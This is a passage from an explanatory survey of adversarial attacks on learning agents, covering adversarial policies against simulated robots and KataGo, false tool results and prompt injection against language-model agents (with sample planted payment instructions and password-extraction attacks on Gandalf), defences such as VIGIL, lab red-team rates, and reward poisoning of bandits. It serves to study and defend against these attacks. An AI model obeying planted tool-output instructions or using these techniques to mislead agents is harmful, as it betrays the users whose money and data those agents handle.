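The permitted errors in these tests were small, with ε between 0.05 and 0.15. Robust training relies on errors being small, because a policy that responded in the same way to every possible input could not do its job. Franzmeyer and colleagues scored attacks by the damage they did, with 100% for the strongest attack. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the victim's inputs, reduced an ordinary attacker's score from 85% to 50% at a budget of 0.05. At a budget of 0.2, SA-ATLA training reduced it only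 from 87% to 79%. When they trained victims directly against an illusory attacker, its score went from 67% to 64%, a change within the margin of error.

A sensor that the attacker could not reach did help. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave CartPole agents one genuine reading, of either the cart or the pole, and trained them under attack so that they would learn to rely on it. The agents became considerably more robust if this reading was informative enough, and a reading of the pole helped more than one of the cart.

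## Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

Many agents share their surroundings with other players, drivers or traders, whose ordinary actions affect what the agents observe. An attacker with no access to a robot's camera feed can still change what the robot sees by walking in front of the camera. An adversarial policy is behavior that one of these other participants has learned in order to make a particular victim perform badly. The attacker can make only the moves that the rules or the laws of physics allow, and the victim's observations are all accurate.

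### Simulated football and wrestling

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Two other games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each agent observes its own body and the position of its opponent's joints.

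A team at OpenAI had trained the victims for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims' policies, so the attacker faced an ordinary MDP, as in McMahan and colleagues' construction.

The attacker could not inspect the victim's network but could play against it without limit. It started from random behaviour and received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

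In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker won 86% of games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The trained blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses at once, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did.

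An adversarial blocker could win You Shall Not Pass by getting in the runner's way or by adopting a posture that the runner's policy handles badly. To test which it was, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blocker kept the same policy and could still get in the way, so if it had been winning by obstruction, the masked runner should have done at least as badly as before. Instead, the masked runner won 99% of games. Masking did not help the runner in general, since it raised an ordinary blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. The adversarial blocker's success therefore depended on the runner seeing it, so it must have won by misleading the runner rather than outplaying it.

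Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. In an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Gleave guessed that victims learn to react to cues useful against normal opponents, such as which way a goalkeeper is facing. An extreme posture might exaggerate such a cue so much that the victim's reaction throws it off balance.

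One defence is to train the runner further against the blocker that beat it. This cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary one. Training against both kinds reduced this problem. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first one had. They lay where the runner would trip over them, so the extra training may have fixed the original confusion but left the runner open to physical interference.

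### Superhuman Go programs

Agents more skilful than the simulated robots might have been harder to mislead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

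KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. A Go program normally searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it found moves that worked against KataGo in particular. It trained first against weak, early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with increasing amounts of search.

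The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the computer scoring rules. Human players would normally have agreed to remove the attacker's hopeless stones and given KataGo the win. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so this was a real error, but a rather technical one. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

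A new attacker, trained against the defended program, exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until the move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original program at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

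Masking is not an option in Go, but other evidence suggests that the attacker was not simply the better player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. It also trained for only about 2,223 GPU-days, or six years on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and a later estimate puts it at 10%.

### Retraining the attacker after each defence

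KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets where known. The last column compares the total compute used to train the new attacker with that used to train the victim.

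| Defence | Earlier attacker | Retrained attacker | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) | 10% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| Cyclic and other positions, to May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 26% |
| Different network design | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

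Training on cyclic positions stopped the attackers that the developer knew about, but not new variants. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack against a version from December 2023. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell to zero after the developer added examples of it to the training. Another cyclic attacker then beat the May 2024 version, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested.

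The compute needed for attacks has not risen steadily with more training of this kind, although Wang and colleagues had hoped that enough of it might make attacks computationally impractical. Adapting the cyclic attacker to the May 2023 version took 1,155 GPU-days, and adapting the result to the May 2024 version took only 293 more, although the second attacker benefited from the first one's training.

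For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat its predecessors' attackers, but the final attacker still won most games at 4,096 visits. A separate attacker, trained with 5% of the victim's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much less effective against a program that searches more, but it also weakened KataGo's play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

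KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It also lost to a cyclic attack, which is evidence against the convolutional explanation. The attacker had used more total compute than this victim, so the result is weak evidence about how much compute such an attack needs. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes the mistake.

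People find these variants almost identical, and an amateur can defeat them by capturing the small group inside the ring first, but KataGo has to learn them more or less one by one. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all. However, finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as defending in the nine-round experiment.

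A defence can also fail because it was designed for a different threat. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks the victim through third parties rather than its direct opponents. A defence designed for doctored inputs had no effect on this attack. Retraining the victims made them more robust, but that robustness collapsed when the attackers were retrained too.

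### Language models as designers of opponents

Recent work uses language models to design an opponent or its training. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the attacker's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o proposes four reward functions, and a separate attacker trains briefly on each. GPT-4o then reviews the training records, picks the best reward function and uses it as the starting point for the next round. Four rounds took 32 calls to GPT-4o.

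The attacker then trains further, with extra reward for influencing the victim at critical moments. Jiang and colleagues find these moments by forcing the victim to act at random in a limited number of states and learning in which states this does the most harm. In Kick and Defend, random actions at arbitrary moments raised the victim's failure rate from 48% to 51%, while the same number at critical moments raised it to 83%.

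In You Shall Not Pass, an attacker with a simple win-or-lose reward succeeded in 51% of games. GPT-4o's reward raised this to 80%, and the extra training raised it to 85%. But Gleave and colleagues had reached 86% in the same game with a simple reward, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned, or the victim may have been harder to beat. It is also unclear whether the new attackers mislead their victims, because GPT-4o's sumo reward encourages staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which any good wrestler tries to do. A test with masked victims would help settle this.

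Jiang and colleagues also report gains in three driving tasks, but these are harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues had left driving out because even the best possible driver may be exploitable when road users depend on one another's cooperation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows the problem in a coin-collecting game with a shared reward. An ordinary attacker reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins, which is not evidence of a flaw in the victims. An attacker trained with a method that discourages such sabotage exposed a real flaw in one victim, which relied on players always passing each other clockwise. That victim's reward was 240 with its training partner and 4.6 with the attacker.

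In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote short programs to attack Gandalf, a game in which a language model guards a password. Each program contained a message to send and a procedure for extracting the password from the reply. Together, the programs beat the first six levels, but they tended to specialise. Asking for the password in code got past checks on the reply, but failed at levels that checked the request. Disguised requests got past those levels, but often produced replies that the earlier checks would have caught.

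### Limited games and victims that keep learning

The cyclic attacker needed about a million training games against frozen copies of KataGo. At a hypothetical limit of 100 games a day, that would take 28 years. The early-passing attack needed about 92,000 games, which would take two and a half years at the same rate.

Such a limit protects a program only if the attacker cannot practise elsewhere. The cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. People transferred the attack far more successfully. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. Other players have since used the method against several other programs. Once someone has found such a weakness in a publicly available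 copy, exploiting it elsewhere may take very few games.

Some attackers need little or no practice against the victim, but they need other information. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict the next move in a board game. At each turn, the attacker picks the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack requires no training games, but it relies on the model's probabilities, which a service could withhold by revealing only the model's chosen moves.

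If the victim kept learning, the attacker would no longer have a fixed target. Gleave compared the frozen victims to a chess player with amnesia, whom an opponent can play repeatedly until some trick works. But a learning victim would have to adapt within a few games, and current methods learn slowly. When KataGo's developer first added cyclic positions to its training, the original attacker's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps.

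KataGo's continuing development offers a partial test of whether further training removes the weakness to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained one cyclic attacker against a series of versions released between August and December 2023. The attacker also beat later versions, so continued practice had not removed the weakness. Its win rate fell quickly after the developer added positions from its games to KataGo's training, which removed that variant of the weakness.

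Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, though they did not test any. However, Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults.

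## Language-model agents given false tool results

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search, a file reader or a payment service. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a bill and pay it. In the common ReAct design, the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

1. The model receives the request and a description of each tool. It writes some brief reasoning and a tool call, in this case a request to open the file.
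2. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result, "Bill amount: 98.70", to the text that the model works from.
3. The model reads all of that text again, including the new result, and writes its next call, a payment of 98.70.
4. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

A language-model agent sees the outcome of its actions, such as a change to a file or a bank account, only through the tool result. A false result stays in the text that the model rereads at every later step. The model's weights do not change during the task, so the harm usually ends when the task does, unless a developer later trains the model on feedback from that task.

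Attackers can tamper with tool results in several ways. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets an agent use tools run by companies that its owner knows little about. An attacker can also edit a web page or document that a tool will return, without changing the tool itself. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this attacker a "Man-in-the-Tool". They judge the attack most feasible where an agent picks third-party tools by their descriptions or outsiders can add documents to its knowledge base, and least feasible in closed systems.

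### Planted instructions and false reports

Prompt injection means planting an instruction in text that a model reads. The instruction can come from the user's own typing (direct injection) or from a tool's output (indirect injection). For example, a bill that an agent has been asked to pay might contain an instruction to send 9,999 to another account first. The model receives the user's request and the tool's output as one stream of text, so it may obey a command in the tool's output.

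A filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't catch a false report, because the report contains no instructions. For example, if a file reader falsely returns "Bill amount: 987.00", the agent pays ten times too much while doing exactly what its user asked. Detecting the error requires comparing the report with other information, such as last month's bill. If the attacker also controls that information and keeps it consistent with the report, the agent, like the victim of an illusory attack, can't detect the error.

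Researchers have studied planted instructions for longer. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted them into tool results in 200 test cases. Instructions to leak user data worked on GPT-4o 86% of the time, but it still completed the user's task 73.1% of the time, down from 75.5%. A user who judged the agent by its finished work would probably not have noticed the leak.

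Xiong and colleagues also inserted a mistaken tool call into an agent's history and tested whether the agent recovered. The completion rate of Qwen2.5-72B barely changed when the call was to the wrong tool, but fell by 13 points when the call was to the right tool with a wrong value. A plausible explanation is that a wrong tool produces an obviously useless result, while a wrong value often produces a normal-looking answer to a different question.

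### False evidence and fake papers

Zhan and colleagues tested two kinds of false report on five agents, in more than 11,000 runs. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and alters results before they reach the agent. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material, so none of the five agents had to judge text written by its own model.

In the first attack, "the Illusion", the agent searches for evidence and decides whether a claim is true. Each search returns ten passages, of which one, three or five are false. The measure is the drift rate, the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong. Abstentions don't count as verdicts, so an agent that abstains on 20 of 100 claims and gets 32 of the others wrong has a drift rate of 32/80, or 40%.

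With clean results, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three in ten to 55.8%, and five in ten to 57.9%. An attacker can therefore cause most of the added errors while controlling only a minority of the evidence. False passages in the neutral tone of a news agency produced a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for hedged rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents have learned to distrust overtly persuasive text.

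They also report a "punishment of honesty", in which agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased cautiously ("results suggest") and 6.8% of those phrased confidently. The percentages for individual agents imply about ten errors against five, and three agents showed no increase. An attacker might be able to discredit a true claim by hedging it, but ten errors are weak evidence for that.

In the second attack, "the Maze", the agent writes a literature review using a real network of 9,878 academic papers, to which the attacker has added fakes. An agent looking for influential work on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, finds a fake paper called "A Comprehensive Survey of the Adam Optimizer", listed with 450 citations. Its references lead to more fakes, which lead back to the survey after two, three or five steps. The attack doesn't require the agent to believe any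 particular false claim, only to follow references as a good researcher would.

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents opened at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs, which the researchers count as entering the trap. In those runs, 55.2% of the papers the agents opened were fake, which is the researchers' measure of waste.

The trap was less severe than these figures suggest. Agents that entered it made an average of 3.8 retrievals, including 2.0 of fake papers, and the limit was ten tool calls. Agents revisited fake papers repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs, although the abstract describes a collapse into "infinite loops". They went round the loop once in 30.6% of runs and used the fakes without looping in 27.0%. The more serious harm may be to the finished reviews, in which GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 confidently cited papers that do not exist.

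Low entry rates can also mislead when a model rarely uses its tools properly. Llama 3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of runs, but it opened a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 entered the trap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 25.3% to 50.9% if we count only the runs in which it did both. Claude did show a real strength, as it often noticed that papers it expected were missing and fell back on what it already knew.

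Agents entered 55.4% of traps built from convincing fake papers attributed to prestigious venues, but 26.4% of those built from fakes with obvious anomalies and invented venues. GPT-4o, however, entered 52.4% of the traps built from the obvious fakes.

### Whether resistance carries over

Zhan and colleagues repeated both attacks on five newer models, with up to 100 scenarios per attack. The table shows drift rates when half the passages were false, and how often the models entered the trap.

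| Agent | Drift rate | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models resist false evidence better, with a mean drift rate of 42.5% compared with 58.4% for the older ones. But they are no better at avoiding the trap, with a mean entry rate of 72.7%, the same as for the older group without Llama 3.

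Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of resistance are independent, but their abstract makes the stronger claim that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other". The table does not support the stronger claim. Among the older agents, excluding Llama 3, which hardly took the test, the one with the least drift entered the fewest traps and the one with the most drift entered the most. Among the newer models, the two with the least drift also had the lowest entry rates. If anything, agents that resist one attack tend to resist the other, though nine agents are too few to settle it.

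The statistical evidence for independence comes from a different test. Zhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when one attack would succeed, using features such as wording and style, and applied it to the other attack. They then repeated the test with the attacks swapped. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58. This suggests that the two attacks depend on different features of a false report, but it does not show whether the same agents resist both.

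Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of all ten but entered 58% of traps, so a buyer who sees an agent do well against false evidence still needs to test it against the other attack.

### When a false tool is worse than no tool

Comparing an agent's performance with clean and corrupted tool results can show how much the corruption harms it, but not whether the agent does worse than it would with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the same agents under three conditions. In the clean condition, the tool returned genuine results. In the misleading condition, it returned false or irrelevant ones. In the no-feedback condition, the agent could still call the tool but received no evidence, so it had to rely on what the model already knew.

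The no-feedback condition keeps the prompt, the number of steps and the form of the answer the same as in the other conditions, so a difference in scores must come from the results the agent received. Asking the model the question directly, without any tools, would be a less suitable baseline because it would change all three, and any of them could affect the score. Comparing the other conditions with no feedback measures how much clean results raise the score and how much misleading results lower it.

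The main tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and FEVER, in which the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues scored HotpotQA by F1, which measures how much the wording of the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored the other tests by the percentage of correct answers. In a smaller pilot, the agent solved school mathematics problems with a calculator whose results were off by about 10%.

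| Test | Model | Clean | No feedback | Misleading | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

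In every row, the agent with a misleading tool did worse than the agent that received nothing. The last column shows how much corruption it would take to make the tool a bad bargain overall. If C, N and M are the scores with clean results, no feedback and misleading results, and each task is either wholly clean or wholly corrupted, then the tool stops being worth having once the corrupted share of tasks exceeds

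(C − N) / (C − M).

This ratio is 56% (22.5 / 40.1) for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, but only 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o can answer more of the questions without the tool, so it gains less from accurate results and can lose more from false ones. More capable models might be even worse off if their knowledge grew faster than their ability to reject false results, but a test of one proprietary model on 100 questions can't establish a trend.

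The no-feedback score may slightly understate how well a model could do without tools. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly in that condition and 73 when asked directly. Llama 3.1's score of 2.9 is so low that the format probably lowered it. A higher score without tools would make the misleading tool look even more harmful.

For HotpotQA, the false results in the table were paragraphs from the wrong pages. Part of the damage came from wasted effort rather than false beliefs. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching for evidence it never found. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic corruption, in which each search returned a page on a related topic that did not contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored without feedback. The calculator is a clearer case of a false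 report, because each wrong number looks like a proper answer and repeating the calculation returns the same wrong number.

When Zhang and colleagues improved the search tool so that it returned the correct supporting pages, Qwen2.5-7B's clean score rose to 54.9, but it still scored only 4.8 with misleading results.

The harm depended on whether the false results persisted. When only the first search returned a wrong page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, far above its no-feedback score and not far below its clean score. An attacker who controls one source among several may therefore do little lasting damage if the agent goes on to consult the others.

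Agents sometimes expressed doubt without acting on it. In Qwen2.5-7B's runs, more hedging after the first search was associated with failure rather than recovery. A monitor that treated expressions of uncertainty as a sign of healthy scepticism would be using the wrong signal.

### Checking results before acting on them

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of tool results, warning the agent in its prompt that its tools might be unreliable raised F1 slightly, by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

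They also tested an automatic check that draws two results for each query and accepts one only if the two share enough words. It accepted no corrupted result in the runs they measured, but this success depends on their having corrupted the two results independently, so that false ones seldom matched. An attacker who knew about the check would return the same false result twice, as the calculator did.

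The check also discarded many genuine results along with the false ones. With 30% of results corrupted, two independent draws are both genuine only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and the check accepted 51% of results. Qwen2.5-7B gained just 0.5 points at this level of corruption. At 70% corruption, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.9 points, while Llama 3.1 lost 4.8.

The difference depends partly on what the agent can do after rejecting a result. At 70% corruption, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27 points on questions it could answer without tools. On the others, where rejecting a false result still left the agent without the correct information, the change was −1.3 points, within the margin of error.

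Zhan and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tested two light defences. One discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other tells the agent to scrutinise tool outputs. No traps succeeded against either defence. For attacks using false evidence, the first defence cut the success rate from 41% to 22%, and the second cut it to 14%. But agents that had completed 83% of tasks on clean inputs completed only 48% with the first defence and 54% with the second.

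In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate defence against attacks that combine a false report with a planted instruction. In one example, the user asks for an account balance, and the tool returns a false report of a system crash, with an instruction to transfer 0.01 to a "safe" account to repair the ledger. In another, the output of a file reader includes a false notice that the payment system is in a special mode and that the agent must pay 9,999 to a given account. The false report gives the agent a reason to obey the instruction. It also makes the attack harder to recognise, because real tools return errors with advice on how to recover.

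Before the agent sees any tool descriptions or results, VIGIL uses one model call to produce a plan and a list of limits, such as "read-only access", from the user's request alone. A second call rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands, urgency and claims of authority. The agent then proposes several next steps without carrying them out, and a verifier checks whether each one stays within the limits and helps fulfil the request. If a step fails the check, the agent tries another.

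The following table gives results for the two attacks that use fabricated run-time feedback, with Qwen3-max as the agent's model. "Task completed" means the agent did what the user asked and ignored the attacker.

| Attack | Defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False return value | None | 75.4% | 12.1% |
| False return value | VIGIL | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| False error | None | 67.3% | 13.3% |
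| False error | VIGIL | 3.3% | 14.7% |

VIGIL almost always stopped the attacker's instruction, but it barely helped the user under the false-error attack. In 82% of those cases, neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. This is probably because removing a command from a fake error message does not bring back the file that the tool failed to return.

VIGIL would probably do less well against a false report that contains no injected command. If the file reader changed 98.70 to 987.00, the rewriting step would have no command to remove, and paying the stated amount to the correct company would serve the user's request. A limit such as "pay no more than 100" would catch the change, but only if the user had included one in the request.

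When there was no attack, VIGIL's effect on task completion varied greatly between models. Qwen3-max completed 79.6% of tasks without the defence and 74.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.3% to 40.8%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a cautious verifier. The attacks were a fixed set of 959 cases, so these tests do not measure how VIGIL would fare against someone who studied its rules and wrote fake errors to satisfy them.

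### Testing planted instructions at scale

Researchers have usually built test environments for agents by hand and chosen where to plant the instructions. *ToolHazard*, by Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), automates both steps. Language models write small working programs that simulate services, then write user tasks and code to check whether each task was completed. An attacking agent looks for text fields that one tool can write to and another reads from, such as the body of an email. It observes which of these fields the victim reads when performing the task normally, then plants an instruction there.

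The resulting benchmark has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks. The tasks take 15.6 steps on average, compared with three or four in similar hand-built benchmarks. The benchmark covers only planted instructions, but it shows how much an attack's measured success rate depends on its wording. Mou and colleagues wrapped each instruction in six wordings. Against GPT-5, the wording familiar from earlier benchmarks succeeded 1.2% of the time, while the most effective one succeeded 59.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 3.5% and 63.2%, and the most effective wording was not the same as for GPT-5.

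Gemini 3.1 Pro looks safer than GPT-5 when results are averaged over all six wordings, with attacks succeeding about 30% of the time compared with 39%. GPT-5 is slightly safer when the attacker uses the most effective wording for each model. The average rate is a suitable measure of the risk from an attacker who knows nothing about the target. The highest rate is closer to what an attacker who knows the defences would achieve, though that attacker could also try other wordings.

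Planted instructions also worked better when the agent saw them early in the task, when they were near the end of a tool result, and when they were in free text rather than a structured format such as JSON, which labels each field. Mou and colleagues then used a separate set of generated environments to train small models, rewarding them for completing the user's task and penalising them for obeying planted instructions. On AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, this training cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 29.2% to 18.3%. It also raised task completion from 43.1% to 52.1%, which is rare for a defence.

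### Rates from the laboratories

Defence-aware attackers defeated the published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. AI companies now use such attackers in some of their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. In one OpenAI test of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. A low success rate by human testers is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94%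 against another sister model, Luna.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a system-card success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Browsing was harder to protect. VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 system card that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Most of the protection in that test came from the safeguards around the model, so it depends on how well they withstand an attacker trying to get past them.

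A small success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so the actual probability is usually lower. A company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day should still care more about the share of situations in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds than about the success rate per attempt.

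## Steering a bandit algorithm by changing its rewards

The agents in the previous sections had finished learning before the attack began. Reward poisoning targets agents that are still learning, and it is easiest to analyse in a multi-armed bandit, the simplest setting in which a learner acts. In each round, the learner picks one of K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward. There are no states, so a choice affects what the learner knows but not which rewards are available later.

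For example, a recommender shows each visitor one of two films and receives a rating from 0 to 1. Film A's ratings average 0.9 and film B's average 0.5. The recommender has to learn these averages by showing both films. An attacker wants it to show film B.

### Lowering the better film's ratings

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that sees which film the recommender has shown and how the visitor rated it, and can change the rating before the recommender receives it. The attacker doesn't know the films' true average ratings. It leaves B's ratings alone and lowers A's.

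Raising B's ratings would also work, but the attacker would have to alter a rating in almost every round, because a successful attack makes the recommender show B almost every time. An attacker who lowers A's ratings alters one only when the recommender shows A, which becomes rare once the attack is working.

Suppose the recommender is ε-greedy: in round t it picks a film at random with probability ε_t, and otherwise shows the film with the higher average so far. Each time it shows A, the attacker lowers the new rating just enough to ensure that

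A's average ≤ B's average − 2β(N),

where N is the number of times the recommender has shown B, and

β(N) = σ √((2/N) · ln(π²KN²/3δ)).

Here σ measures the noise in a single rating, and δ is a small probability of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of a film's genuine ratings always stays within β of its true mean. B's average may therefore be up to β too high when the attacker acts and up to β too low later, so it can fall by at most 2β. A's average stays below B's, and the recommender shows B whenever it isn't exploring.

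That leaves only the random choices. Learners usually explore less over time, for instance with ε_t = cK/t for some constant c. The chance of showing A in round t is then c/t, and these chances add up to roughly c · ln T over T rounds. If the recommender has shown A n times, the attacker has lowered its ratings by a total of

n × (A's genuine average − B's average + 2β(N)).

The margin 2β(N) shrinks towards zero as B's ratings accumulate, so the attacker eventually has to change A's rating by only about 0.4, the true gap between the films, each time the algorithm shows A. The total change to the ratings therefore grows only as log T.

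### The cost over a million recommendations

Suppose the recommender shows each film once and then explores with probability ε_t = min(1, 10/t). It chooses at random up to round 10, explores 1% of the time by round 1,000, and explores at a rate of once per 100,000 rounds by the end. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expected results are as follows.

| Rounds | Times A is shown | Total reduction in A's ratings |
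|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 62 | 25 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 97 | 39 |

Over a million rounds, the recommender shows the worse film, B, about 999,938 times, and its visitors lose about 400,000 rating points compared with always seeing A. The attacker changes at most 62 ratings. Raising B's ratings instead would have required adding about 400,000 points in total, 16,000 times the total change made in this attack.

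Without an attack, the same recommender would show B about 62 times while exploring and lose 0.4 each time, for a total regret of 25. The attacker's changes to the rewards also add up to 25, because the attacker changes rewards only when the recommender explores, and a good learner keeps exploration to a minimum.

Jun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When two arms differed by 0.1 in average reward, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without an attack.

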